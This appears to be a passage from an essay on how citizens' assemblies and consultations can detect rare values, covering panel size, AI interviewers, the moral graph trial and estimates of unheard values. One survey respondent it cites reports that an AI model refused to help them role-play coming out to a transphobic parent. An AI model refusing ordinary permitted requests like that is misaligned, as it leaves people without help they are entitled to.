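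Brustle and colleagues measure the difference between the panel and the population with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If the population's answers to a question are piles of earth along a scale from 0 to 1, and the panel's answers are another set of piles with the same total weight, the distance is the least work it takes to turn one set into the other. Work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves. For example, if renters (1) and owners (0) each make up half of the population, but 60% of the panel rents, a tenth of the earth has to move the full length of the scale, so the distance is 0.1. They call a panel ε-representative if the distance is at most ε.

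They prove that a random panel will be ε-representative on ℓ traits at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if its size is at least a constant times

(1/ε)² × (ln ℓ + ln(1/δ))

This formula doesn't include the size of the population. Going from 10 traits to 100 at 95% probability takes only about 43% more people, while halving ε to get greater precision quadruples the size of the panel. With a single yes-or-no trait, the distance is the gap between two percentages, and the usual polling formula gives 97 members for an ε of 0.1, 385 for 0.05 and 1,537 for 0.025.

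But a panel can pass this test while leaving out a rare group entirely. Suppose the missing group makes up a share p of the population, and the panel mirrors everyone else perfectly. To turn the panel's piles into the population's, leave a share 1 − p of the earth where it is and move the remaining p to where the missing group belongs. None of it has to move further than the full range of the trait, so

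distance ≤ p × range

For a 1% group and a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is at most 0.01, so a panel with no one from the group easily passes at an ε of 0.05. To rule this out, organisers would need an ε below 0.01. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait, that requires a panel of more than 9,600 people, although 299 are enough for a 95% chance of including someone from the group.

A small distance can change a panel's decision when the stakes are unequal. In the earlier example of the automated phone line, 99% of patients would gain 1 unit of well-being each and 1% would lose 150, so the average patient would lose 0.51. A panel without any of the losers would see an average gain of 1 and approve the line. Leaving out the losers shifts the average by 1.51 units, which is only 1% of the 151-unit range, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

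The same problem affects Brustle and colleagues' results about decisions. If a panel divides a budget among m projects in the way that is best for its own members, on the order of (m/ε²) × ln(1/ε) members are enough to keep the expected average cost to the population within ε of the lowest possible. They also prove that any decision rule needs at least on the order of m/ε² members to achieve this. But they measure each person's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, where wrongly approving the phone line would be an error of 0.51/151, or about 0.003, which most organisers would consider negligible.

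These theorems also assume that everyone who is drawn takes part. Brustle and colleagues leave panels with quotas as an open problem.

### How good the panel's decision is

In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) judge a panel by its decision alone. They place people and options on the same map, where the farther an option is from a person, the less it suits them. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The distortion is the expected total distance from that option to the whole population, divided by the same total for the best option, so a panel that always picks the best option scores 1.

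Any lottery that gives everyone an equal chance has a distortion of at most 3, even if it selects only one person. A small panel picked without a lottery can have a distortion of nearly 5. With m options, a plain lottery brings the distortion down to 1 + ε if the panel's size is of the order of ln(m/ε)/ε², again regardless of population size. Caragiannis and colleagues show that no method could do much better. For ten options and an ε of 0.1, their proof uses a panel of about 12,000 people. Typical cases are much easier than the worst case. In simulations with Austrian and American survey data, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 people.

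Brustle and colleagues give more practical numbers for a panel choosing a site for a facility. A random panel of 51 people has at least a 95% chance of choosing a site that is at most three times as far from the best site as the average person is.

A plain lottery can have low distortion on average and still occasionally draw a very bad panel. If nearly everyone lives next to one option, it could draw the whole panel from the few who live next to the other, and in a large population that panel's distortion would be enormous. With Fair Greedy Capture, no panel of three or more can have a distortion above 127, which is a weak guarantee but doesn't get worse as the population grows.

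Distortion is also a poor guide to rare values. Put the receptionists at 0 on a scale and the automated phone line at 150. The 10 patients who would lose 150 units each stand at 0. The other 990 would gain one unit, so they stand at 75.5, one unit closer to the automated line than to the receptionists. A panel with none of the 10 chooses the automated line, at a total cost of

990 × 74.5 + 10 × 150 = 75,255

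Keeping the receptionists would give a total distance of 990 × 75.5, or 74,745. The ratio is 1.007, which is nearly perfect, even though the decision leaves patients 510 units worse off in total. The model has to put people who hardly care about the choice roughly halfway between the two options, far from both. Their distances make up nearly all of the total, so the loss to the 10 patients barely changes the ratio.

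### The dispute over small panels

Spada and Peixoto argue that most panels are too small to represent a population even on common opinions. If 60% of the public supports a policy, supporters will usually make up between 45% and 75% of a random panel of 40 before discussion begins. Quotas can't do much about this, because just five traits produce the 1,250 combinations described in the previous section, far more than a panel of 40 can include.

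Spada and Peixoto add that a larger panel wouldn't solve the problem of group effects, where members influence one another and the final decision depends partly on who happened to speak first or argue well. They compare a panel to a single group in a medical trial that treats people in groups. Adding people to that group shows little about how other groups would respond, so researchers would do better to add groups. By this reasoning, a single panel of 400 may still be a poor guide to what the public would decide after deliberating.

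Many practitioners rely on a high voting threshold to make up for a small panel. Carson says newDemocracy makes no claim to statistical representation, but the foundation still checks its panel sizes against the polling formula. With a margin of error of 15 points, the formula gives 43 members. If 80% of them support a recommendation, at least 65% of the public would probably reach a similar conclusion after the same process. For a South Australian jury on the nuclear fuel cycle, the foundation wanted 99% confidence and a margin of seven points, which required 340 jurors.

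In *How representative is it really?* (2023), Redman, Spada and Peixoto debate this reasoning. Redman, who directs research at newDemocracy, defends the 80% threshold and considers the juries "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". Spada and Peixoto reply that demanding near-consensus can favour shallow agreement and the status quo, and may discourage minorities from taking part. They also say that stratification can't justify a panel of 70 or fewer, so organisers who want one need a political reason, such as a past failure to include some group.

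Their best objection is that the panel may never hear an argument that would change its decision. If the lottery leaves out a group that would have persuaded the panel to choose option B, the panel may choose option A by an overwhelming majority. The 80% threshold protects against a panel that happens to contain too many supporters of A, but not against a missing argument, because everyone present may agree only because they haven't heard it. For example, a panel of 40 fluent speakers could unanimously approve the automated phone line.

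Redman points out that members can ask for more information and choose additional speakers, and that panels regularly use this to hear from people whose views are missing. This is probably a better answer for rare values than the voting threshold. One speaker who stutters could explain the problem to all 40 members, and inviting that speaker costs much less than adding 259 seats. But somebody has to notice that the view is missing. Random selection is useful partly because it sometimes seats people nobody would have thought to invite.

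Redman also says that panels drawn by lot are more representative than traditional consultations. Spada and Peixoto agree that these panels are usually more diverse but attribute some of this to bigger recruitment budgets. They know of only one study that compares a random invitation with an open one in otherwise similar processes, and it found little difference in inclusiveness.

### Parallel panels and targeted panels

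To reduce group effects, Spada and Peixoto suggest recruiting one large sample, dividing it at random into several independent panels, and combining their results. They know of nobody who has tried this. Combining the results would be fairly simple if every panel ranked the same list of options, because organisers could average the rankings. If the panels write their own proposals, someone has to merge them. With 100 groups of ten people and one idea per group, everyone would have 100 ideas to discuss. A process with 1,000 participants would normally need hundreds of moderators. AI mediation might reduce that number, but some people would still refuse invitations.

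Ten random panels of 40 have a 98% chance of including at least one person with a value held by 1% of people, the same as one panel of 400. On average, about three of the ten panels would include such a person. If those three recommend keeping a human receptionist and the other seven don't mention it, averaging the panels' recommendations would drop it. Averaging is meant to remove the quirks of individual panels, but it also removes rare values that only some panels had the chance to hear. Organisers could avoid this by collecting every concern that any panel raises and sending the full list to all of them before the final vote.

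Spada and Peixoto consider it more practical to target a known failure of inclusion. An earlier planning process in Vancouver had failed to recruit renters, so the organisation Mass LBP designed the 2014 Grandview-Woodland assembly to correct this. Targeting takes far fewer seats than a larger lottery. Organisers would have to expand a random panel from 40 to 299 members to raise the chance of including someone with a value held by 1% of the population from 33% to 95%. A panel of 45 could achieve the same by reserving a few seats for people with a known experience.

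Spada and Peixoto also suggest justifying lotteries as a way to stop organised groups from dominating, which a small panel can do without representing everybody. They give the example of an online forum where President Obama's White House invited the public to submit questions and vote on them. About 92,000 people posted questions, and seven of the ten most popular about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that supported it. A lottery would have made the forum much harder for one group to dominate. But a lottery would also make it harder for a charity for people who stutter to get its members into a consultation on phone lines.

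## Getting a rare value voiced and recorded

Someone who holds a rare value can take part in an entire process without anyone else learning of that value. They may not realise that it is relevant to the question, they may prefer to keep it to themselves, or the note-taker may misunderstand them. The elicitation rate (q) depends on all three.

Suppose a patient who stutters has a 70% chance of thinking of the value when a health service asks about its phone line, a 60% chance of then saying it, and a 70% chance that the note-taker records it correctly. Then q is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. If a more comfortable setting raised the chance of saying it to 90%, q would rise to 44%, and organisers would need a third fewer participants.

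### Asking for more

Weller and colleagues collected 1,147 interviews, in 28 sets, in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or the qualities of a good team leader. To see what short answers would lose, they cut each list to its first three items. Ten full lists usually contained at least 95% of the items that at least a fifth of people named, while ten shortened lists contained about 53%.

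The same data also show what happens to qualities that fewer than a fifth of people name. Twenty people's full lists of what makes a good team leader contained 98 different qualities, 94 of which were each named by three people at most. The same 20 people's shortened lists contained only 41 qualities. Ten full lists contained 62, so letting people finish their lists added more qualities than doubling the number of people. Common qualities tend to come to mind first, so rare ones appear further down the list.

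Asking each person for only a few answers can also make a process look complete when it isn't. With three answers per person, the researchers' model predicted that after a median of 16 people, each further person would add less than one new item. With full lists, reaching that point took 75 people. Organisers who stop when interviews bring nothing new may therefore stop too early if they ask each person for only a few answers.

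An interviewer can get a longer list by repeating back what someone has said and asking what else there is. Weller and colleagues cite work by Brewer in which this produced about 50% more items. The gain for values could be quite different, because naming fruits is easier than explaining why a phone call feels humiliating.

The wording of a follow-up question probably matters too. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a standard web survey or to one of two versions with a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot asked at most one follow-up per open question, usually a request to elaborate. Answers became more specific and gave more reasons, but the added words were no more distinctive than those everyone else used. People seem to have elaborated on their original point without raising a new one.

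Word counts are a crude test for new ideas, and the questions were about familiar subjects such as the economy. Still, "Can you say more about that?" prompts people to elaborate on their first consideration, while "What else matters to you here?" prompts them to raise another, so organisers looking for rare values need to ask both. But follow-ups doubled the average survey length from three minutes to six and made people two or three percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question.

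### Private interviews with a language model

Long interviews used to require a trained interviewer, but language models have made them much cheaper. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had a model interview 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning. The interviewees wrote 142% more words than people who answered in ordinary text boxes. They mentioned caring for pets, which a researcher listing answers in advance could easily have left out, as often as religion and spirituality. Sociologists who read transcripts on several topics judged the model comparable to an average human expert interviewing by text chat.

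Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a language model or a trained but non-expert person. The interviews covered a time when the student got help with their studies and a time when they needed help but didn't ask for it. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but students got 31 questions on average from the model and 14 from the human interviewers, and they wrote 65% more to the model. Their answers were about equally specific, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable advantage for the human interviewers.

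On the first day, the model repeated questions and once produced long passages of unrelated text, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system. The model was small and from 2023, and a current one would probably do better.

Their interview guide started with a concrete event, then moved on to feelings and then to general views. This order suits experiential values because a patient can describe hanging up mid-sentence without having worked out which value is at stake.

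It is less clear whether people are more willing to tell a machine something awkward. Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some said they preferred the AI because it didn't judge them. But in Guven and colleagues' study, five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. Those five may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists privacy concerns and the lack of human contact among the drawbacks of AI interviewers.

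None of these experiments compared private answers with answers given in front of other participants, the comparison that assembly organisers most need. A private written interview would at least spare someone who stutters from speaking in front of a room. Organisers could also hold these interviews before the first meeting and read out every concern without names. The group would then hear the value even if its holder never mentioned it again, though on a small panel people might guess whose it was.

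### Checking that the record is right

A note-taker who has never heard a value before may file it under one that sounds similar. Auditors can later compare summaries with transcripts, but only the participant knows what they meant, so it seems sensible to ask the participant right away.

But people too readily confirm a chatbot's interpretation of their answers. In the other chatbot version of the survey by Barari and colleagues, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the participant whether it had understood correctly. When the question was why they held their view of the economy, participants confirmed the chatbot's category 96% of the time, but independent human coders agreed with it only 67% of the time. Across the questions, participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers.

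This habit is especially bad for rare values, because a value without a category belongs under "none of the above". If a patient says the phone line hangs up before they can get their words out, and a chatbot asks whether their concern is "technical faults", they may well say yes. It would be better to show them the summary and ask what it leaves out.

### Being the only one in the room

If one person in a hundred holds a value, then 82% of random 40-person panels with at least one such person will have exactly one. That person has to raise a concern that nobody else in the room shares.

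*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) cites considerable evidence from experimental psychology, juries and public hearings that people with more education and higher status speak more often. It also describes two explanations for why groups drift towards what most members already think: people in the minority fear for their reputation, and the majority can supply more arguments. Both would make it harder for the only person who holds a value to speak up or persuade anyone.

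A critical mass is a number of minority members large enough for them to speak freely. These findings make the need for one plausible, but they are mostly about status and majority opinion, and they don't show whether the number is two or ten. The number may also depend on how the group decides. Karpowitz and colleagues cite a review by Mendelberg, who concluded that the effect of a decision rule varies with the kind of group. Requiring unanimity can make friends, women or social equals more willing to listen to minority views, but among strangers of unequal status, the only person who holds a value might feel pressure to give in.

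### Talking separately first

Members of a disadvantaged group can also discuss an issue among themselves, which political theorists call enclave deliberation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Karpowitz and colleagues quote, observes that low-status people are often quiet in mixed groups, so separate groups can develop ideas that would not otherwise emerge. But he warns that like-minded people tend to push one another towards more extreme positions. *Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, reports earlier research showing that such groups can also amplify errors in reasoning.

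Karpowitz and colleagues tried separate discussion in Silicon Valley in 2006, when more than 40 cities were planning a wireless broadband network. They recruited 12 people from groups unlikely to have broadband at home, including disabled people, rural residents and people on low incomes. Over three weekends, the panel questioned experts and agreed on recommendations. After the first weekend, many members couldn't name anything they disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. Ten said the process had made them rethink their initial positions.

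One of the panel's longest arguments was about free broadband for poorer residents. Some members worried that people like themselves wouldn't value a free service, or that it would be worse than the one others paid for. A committed minority wanted it to be free anyway. The panel finally recommended a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. Better-off residents might have supported free broadband without thinking that it could be second-rate.

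The panel was small, and the comparison group of 15 people didn't deliberate. Without a mixed panel for comparison, we can't tell whether the same members would have kept their worries about free broadband to themselves in front of richer neighbours. The study is better evidence that a separate group can disagree productively than that such a group brings out values a mixed group would miss.

The risk that a group will adopt extreme positions probably depends on what its members share, which may be an opinion, a similar relationship to the issue, or an identity. According to Karpowitz and colleagues, groups are most likely to polarise when discussion highlights a shared identity and when they meet regularly without hearing competing views. A health service could reduce the risk by inviting people who have put off making phone calls, whatever they think of the automated line, and letting them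 question its designers.

Karpowitz and colleagues recommend that a separate group hear from outsiders before and after its own discussion. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways to combine separate groups with more representative ones. It illustrates its advice with dialogues on racism that the American organisation Everyday Democracy ran.

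### Spreading people out or seating them together

Assemblies that work at small tables face a similar choice between spreading people who share an experience across the room and seating them together. Spreading them out lets more tables hear about the experience directly, and Karpowitz and colleagues cite evidence that disagreement helps people think of more reasons for different positions, including ones they don't hold. Seating them together lets them encourage one another and work out what they want to say, but most of the assembly will hear it second-hand.

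Suppose four members of a 40-person assembly hold a value, and the assembly sits at five tables of eight. Each holder has a 30% chance of getting the value into the record if no one else at their table holds it, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Assume for simplicity that one holder's success doesn't affect another's.

| Seating | Chance that the value is recorded | Average number of tables where it is |
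|---|---|---|
| One holder at each of four tables | 76% | 1.2 |
| Two holders at each of two tables | 97% | 1.7 |
| All four at one table | 97% | 1.0 |

Pairs do best here because one companion is enough to raise each person's chance of voicing the value to 60%. If it took three, pairs would have only a 76% chance of getting the value recorded, and seating all four people together would be safest. If company made no difference, the chance of getting it recorded would be 76% however people sat, and spreading them out would reach the most tables.

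The rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured real ones. Organisers who are unsure could seat the four together for the first session and spread them out for the next. Organisers should ask the four first, since someone who hides a stutter may not want to sit at a table for people who stutter.

For values that nobody anticipated, organisers have to rely on private interviews and open questions.

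### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues ran a trial that combined private interviews with a way for participants to support values they hadn't thought of themselves. The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

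A GPT-4 chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It summarised the answers on a values card, a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. About 97% of participants got a card. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 distinct values. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

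Each participant also compared values by reading three stories, written by GPT-4, about people who used to act on one value and now acted on another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most participants thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows a moral graph.

They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. Each value passes most of its score along its arrows to the values that participants judged wiser, so being judged wiser than a high-ranking value raises a value's score more than being judged wiser than a low-ranking one.

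For example, suppose patients judge courtesy wiser than speed, low cost and convenience, but judge having time to finish a sentence wiser than courtesy. Courtesy wins three comparisons and time to finish wins only one, but under PageRank's usual settings time to finish ranks first, with a score of 0.38 to courtesy's 0.34. A value that few people thought of can therefore reach the top if others recognise it as wiser than a popular one.

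Klingefjord and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abortion conversations. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants explicitly said they had had or considered an abortion. These yielded 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers counted judgements from more participants, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes instead.

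This result is encouraging because nobody had decided in advance whose experience should count. It suggests that people can recognise a value as wise without having had the experience from which someone else learned it, as one would expect from Harman and Kind's replies to Paul. If so, a rare value may need only one person to voice it clearly.

But Informed Autonomy is one value on one question, and it was the most common of the 20. Values that only one or two of the 60 people expressed would be a much harder test. The experience wasn't very rare either. Sixty conversations are 12% of 500, and a random sample of 24 people has a 95% chance of including someone with an experience that common. Participants who had never considered an abortion may also have arrived at Informed Autonomy on their own, in which case its rise would be weaker evidence for the value of experience.

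GPT-4's role in the comparisons is another reason for caution. The researchers told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. At three stories each, 500 people made at most 1,500 judgements, an average of 15 or fewer per arrow. Reversing a single arrow can change the ranking a great deal. In the phone line example, time to finish would fall from first place to joint last if the arrow between it and courtesy were reversed.

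*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on its own trial, counts 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. The organisers dropped only two of these because participants disagreed about the direction. This agreement might mean that people have similar ideas of wisdom, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. Researchers could test which by having GPT-4 argue for each change in both directions and showing the two versions to different people.

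GPT-4 also influenced the wording of the values. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian woman opposed to abortion received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed with it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the organisers wanted to build one model for everybody. She repeated her condition twice more, but the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card. Edelman and colleagues say the method filters out ideological slogans to reveal people's underlying criteria, but here it also left out a condition she plainly cared about.

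Merging similar cards could lose more. When the researchers asked participants about their merged cards, 95% felt the card represented them well. But in a sample of 500, a value held by one person in a hundred would have only about five holders. Merging could misrepresent all five and lower the approval figure by just one percentage point.

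## Estimating what has not been heard

After a round of interviews, organisers have a list of values and want to know how many are missing. They can't work this out from the detection formula, which gives only the chance of hearing one value of a chosen prevalence. But the list contains some clues. Interview researchers look at how quickly new themes stopped appearing. Ecologists, who have the same problem with species, count the species they have seen only once or twice.

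### Stopping when nothing new comes up

Saturation, or stopping when interviews bring nothing new, goes back to Glaser and Strauss, who in 1967 described the point at which new data no longer help a researcher develop a category in a theory. *Saturation in qualitative research* finds four meanings of the word in use since then. Under one, researchers stop once they have examples of every category they chose in advance, which they can do without hearing anything unexpected.

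Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a way to calculate saturation, which many researchers simply announce they have reached. Researchers count the different themes in a base of about four interviews, then the new themes in the next run of two or three, and divide the second number by the first. If the result is above a threshold, such as 5%, they do another interview, move the run forward by one and calculate again.

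In their worked example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes. The fifth and sixth add seven new themes (19% of the first 37), the sixth and seventh add four (11%), and the seventh and eighth add one (3%), so the researchers stop. They report saturation at the sixth interview, with two more to confirm it.

Guest and colleagues tested the method by drawing 10,000 random resamples from each of three sets of interviews. In the most varied set, 60 interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa, the 5% rule with runs of two typically stopped after eight or nine interviews, when researchers would have heard about 63% of the themes. A stricter rule, requiring three interviews in a row with nothing new, typically stopped after 16, at 76%. In the two more uniform sets, the same rules stopped at about 79% and 90%. These are shares of the themes found in each full set of interviews, so the shares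 of all themes in the population must be lower.

Guest and colleagues accept that nobody can know what five more interviews would have added. They rely on evidence that the most common themes come up early, which gives little assurance that rare ones have been heard.

Other researchers have applied the method to very few people. *Knowledge-Based Support for Adhesive Selection* (2023) reports saturation after four interviews, because the fourth added only one of the 26 codes (4%). But Guest and colleagues would count those four interviews as the base and look for new themes only after them. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of care homes, reports that new codes fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth. Even a random sample of five carers would have a 59% chance of missing a concern shared by one carer in ten.

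Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault (2020), in *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data*, statistically tested a claim of saturation from a study that had identified 67 themes in interviews with 12 nurses. How often each theme came up in the first nine interviews explained 51% of the variation in how often it came up in the last three. Fofana and colleagues consider this enough to show saturation on the main themes. It is much weaker evidence about rare themes, which contribute little to a statistic based on how often each theme comes up.

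### Why a quiet run is weak evidence

Suppose 20 values remain unheard, each held by 1% of patients independently of the others, and patients mention every value they hold. The chance that the next three interviews bring up none of the 20 is

0.99^(20 × 3) = 0.55

Three interviews in a row are more likely than not to produce nothing new. If a person who holds a value has only a 30% chance of getting it into the record, the probability of such a run rises to 84%.

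Checking for a quiet run after every interview increases the risk of stopping too early, because researchers stop at the first one. In the same example, if patients mention everything, the chance of a run of three within the next ten interviews is over 95%. By the tenth of these, researchers would on average have heard only two of the 20 values.

Real answers can follow a similar pattern. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey* simulated smaller samples from an earlier study of the burden of medical treatment. After 30 patients, the next patient had a 32% chance of adding at least one new theme, and after 100 the chance was still 12%. At those rates, the next three patients would add no new themes about 31% of the time after 30 patients and 68% of the time after 100. It took 150 patients to find 92% of the themes in the original study.

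*Big Meaning* (2025) compared randomly chosen documents with documents chosen by AI. Counting codes in retrospect made the random documents look saturated when they weren't, which the paper calls "pseudo-saturation". New codes kept appearing even in the AI-chosen documents, which stopped adding much only when coders grouped the codes into broader themes.

### Rare codes and purposive samples

Purposive sampling, or deliberately choosing people who are likely to add something, can shorten the search. The simulations in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* covered 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 information sources (such as interviewees) and between 1 and 101 codes. Van Rijnsoever counted how many sources a researcher would need for a 95% chance of finding every code at least once.

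The number of sources needed depended far more on the average chance of finding a code in a source than on the number of codes. When that chance was very low, random sampling could require more than 4,000 sources, however many codes there were. When it averaged about 30%, fewer than 100 sources were enough, and at 40%, fewer than 50 were.

The rarest codes probably explain the very high numbers. A code in these populations could occur in as few as two of the 5,000 sources, and a researcher would have to sample about 3,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding such a code. Adding more codes of ordinary prevalence has much less effect.

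In one case mentioned earlier, 46 purposively chosen people could replace a random sample of more than 1,000. But van Rijnsoever didn't count the sources that would have added nothing new. Researchers would have to find and talk to these people before ruling them out, so they might have to approach many more than 46.

### Values heard once

Organisers who have a random sample can estimate how much they are missing. Suppose they have recorded n expressions of values, and f₁ values have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next expression is of a new value is

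f₁ ÷ n

To see why, we can pick one of the n expressions at random and treat it as the last. It would have been new if nobody else had expressed the same value, which is true of f₁ of the n expressions, so the chance of this is f₁/n. The next person to speak has nearly the same chance of expressing a new value. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) gives a formal derivation that makes no assumption about how common the different species are, which is useful for values because organisers don't know their prevalence.

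Subtracting the estimate from one gives the sample coverage, the share of all value expressions in the population that belong to values already on the list.

To estimate how many values are missing, organisers also need f₂, the number that have come up exactly twice. The Chao estimate of the number of unheard values is

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose that all values are equally common and that a sample of this size contains λ expressions of each on average. The numbers of values heard never, once and twice will then be roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives λ² ÷ λ², or 1, which matches the first, so the formula recovers the number of values never heard. If some values are rarer than others, the formula gives only a minimum, because very rare values mostly go unheard and add little to f₁ or f₂.

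*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the estimate to music, points out that when the estimated total is a minimum, the calculated share of items already found is a maximum. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses the estimate to judge how complete a catalogue of chants is, and gives as one reason that a low estimate is less likely to exaggerate the benefit of further cataloguing. For organisers who fear missing an important value, stopping too early is the greater danger, and a low estimate doesn't protect them from it.

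In an invented example, 500 people each give one value. They give 85 different values, of which 20 come up once and 10 come up twice. (The trial by Klingefjord and colleagues also had 500 participants and 85 values, but these frequencies are made up.) The estimates are

20 ÷ 500 = 4%

20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20

The next person has about a 4% chance of adding a new value, and at least 20 values remain unheard. Coverage is 96%, but the organisers have heard 85 of at least 105 values, or at most 81%. Coverage is higher because the missing values are rare. Together they make up 4% of all expressions, so if there are 20 of them, on average only one person in 500 would give any particular one.

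Three more people would add nothing 88% of the time, so organisers who stop after three interviews in a row with no new value would probably stop here. The Good–Turing estimate is a better basis for the decision. An estimate of 4% means they would need about 25 more interviews for each new value at first. If an interview costs £40, the next value will cost about £1,000, and they can decide whether it is worth that much. Guest and colleagues describe earlier work that similarly defines saturation as the point at which another participant costs more than the expected information is worth.

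The 4% is itself uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, because it depends on only 20 values.

### How well the estimates have predicted

A good test would be to estimate the total early, then continue interviewing and compare the estimate with what turns up. Weller and colleagues' figures for fruits come close to such a test. The first ten people named 51 fruits, and a version of the Chao estimate put the total at 67 or more. All 33 people together named 62, and the estimate rose to 73. The early estimate was therefore fairly good, although another model gave 88 from the same ten people.

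A simpler model, which projected the decline in new items per person, did worse. It estimated totals of 53 fruits and 57 holidays, but people had already named 62 of each.

The Chao estimates for holidays were less consistent. One group of 24 people named 62 holidays, for an estimated total of 100. Another group of 23 named 90, for an estimated total of 200. Both estimates can be correct as minimums, but organisers would draw quite different conclusions from them about how much they had missed.

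Estimates varied even more for the qualities of a good team, which are closer to values than fruits or holidays are. A group of 36 people named 136 qualities, and a group of 31 named 135. A different model fitted these lists better than Chao's and gave estimated totals of 1,615 and 607. So many qualities were named by only one or two people that the lists contained too little information to settle the total. For values, organisers should probably trust the estimated chance of hearing something new more than any estimate of how many values exist.

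### What 1,500 people wanted from AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers who had described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. They sorted the answers into 51 categories, most from an existing framework of human values. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

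| Respondents who mentioned the category | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 to 14 | 11 |
| 15 to 149 | 10 |
| 150 or more | 13 |

Of the 42 categories that anyone mentioned, 19 were each mentioned by fewer than 1% of respondents. Four came up only once, including showing respect for elders and making money for the AI's developers, which the one respondent who mentioned it opposed.

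Each person could mention several values, so the Good–Turing calculation should use the number of people. It gives 4 ÷ 1,500, or about one new category for every 375 further respondents. The Chao estimate is 4² ÷ (2 × 4), or at least two unheard categories. The framework contained nine categories that nobody mentioned, including democracy and forgiveness. Nine is consistent with a minimum of two, although perhaps nobody wants some of these things from an AI.

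These figures make the survey look almost complete largely because the categories are broad and the list is fixed. One respondent wanted an AI to "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs", which is close to what a caller who stutters might want from a phone line. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put this answer under "Helpful, Friendship & Love", which 362 people mentioned, many of whom simply asked for a friendly or kind AI. Another respondent was frustrated that an AI model had refused to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. That answer appears in the discussion of "Social Order", the category for AI guardrails, which 162 people mentioned. If each of these answers had its own category, more values would come up only once, and both estimates might be higher.

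The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, and the survey asked for what came to mind. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, people may leave out things they want but take for granted. The estimates can only predict what additional people would say in reply to the same question, not what the first 1,500 would have added if an interviewer had asked what else mattered to them.

### Merging and miscoding

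The same 500 answers from the invented example can give very different estimates, depending on how analysts code them.

| Coding | Heard once | Heard twice | Chance that the next value is new | Minimum unheard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 4% | 20 |
| Ten values heard once are merged into common ones | 10 | 10 | 2% | 5 |
| Analysts split common values, which adds 20 heard once | 40 | 10 | 8% | 80 |
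| Analysts mistake ten ordinary answers for new values | 30 | 10 | 6% | 45 |

Since the right level of detail depends on the purpose, organisers could publish estimates for both a coarse and a fine version of the list.

Coding mistakes matter because the estimates depend on so few answers. In the last row of the table, analysts have miscoded only 2% of the answers, yet the estimated minimum number of unheard values has more than doubled. Mistakenly coding a rare value as a common one lowers this estimate.

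Coders of values often disagree. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person independently code a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If recoding all the answers had reduced two of the categories with two mentions to one mention each, the Chao estimate would have risen from two to nine.

They also let a language model build its own list of codes as it read the answers. The codes were useful at first, but as the number of answers grew they became too broad or redundant, and the model rarely corrected them. Broad codes hide values that should count as heard once, and redundant codes make other values look as if they were heard only once. A human analyst should therefore read every answer behind a value heard only once, which in the invented example means 20 answers instead of 500. Checking a sample of the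 common codes would also show whether they contain values that need their own codes.

### Who the estimates leave out

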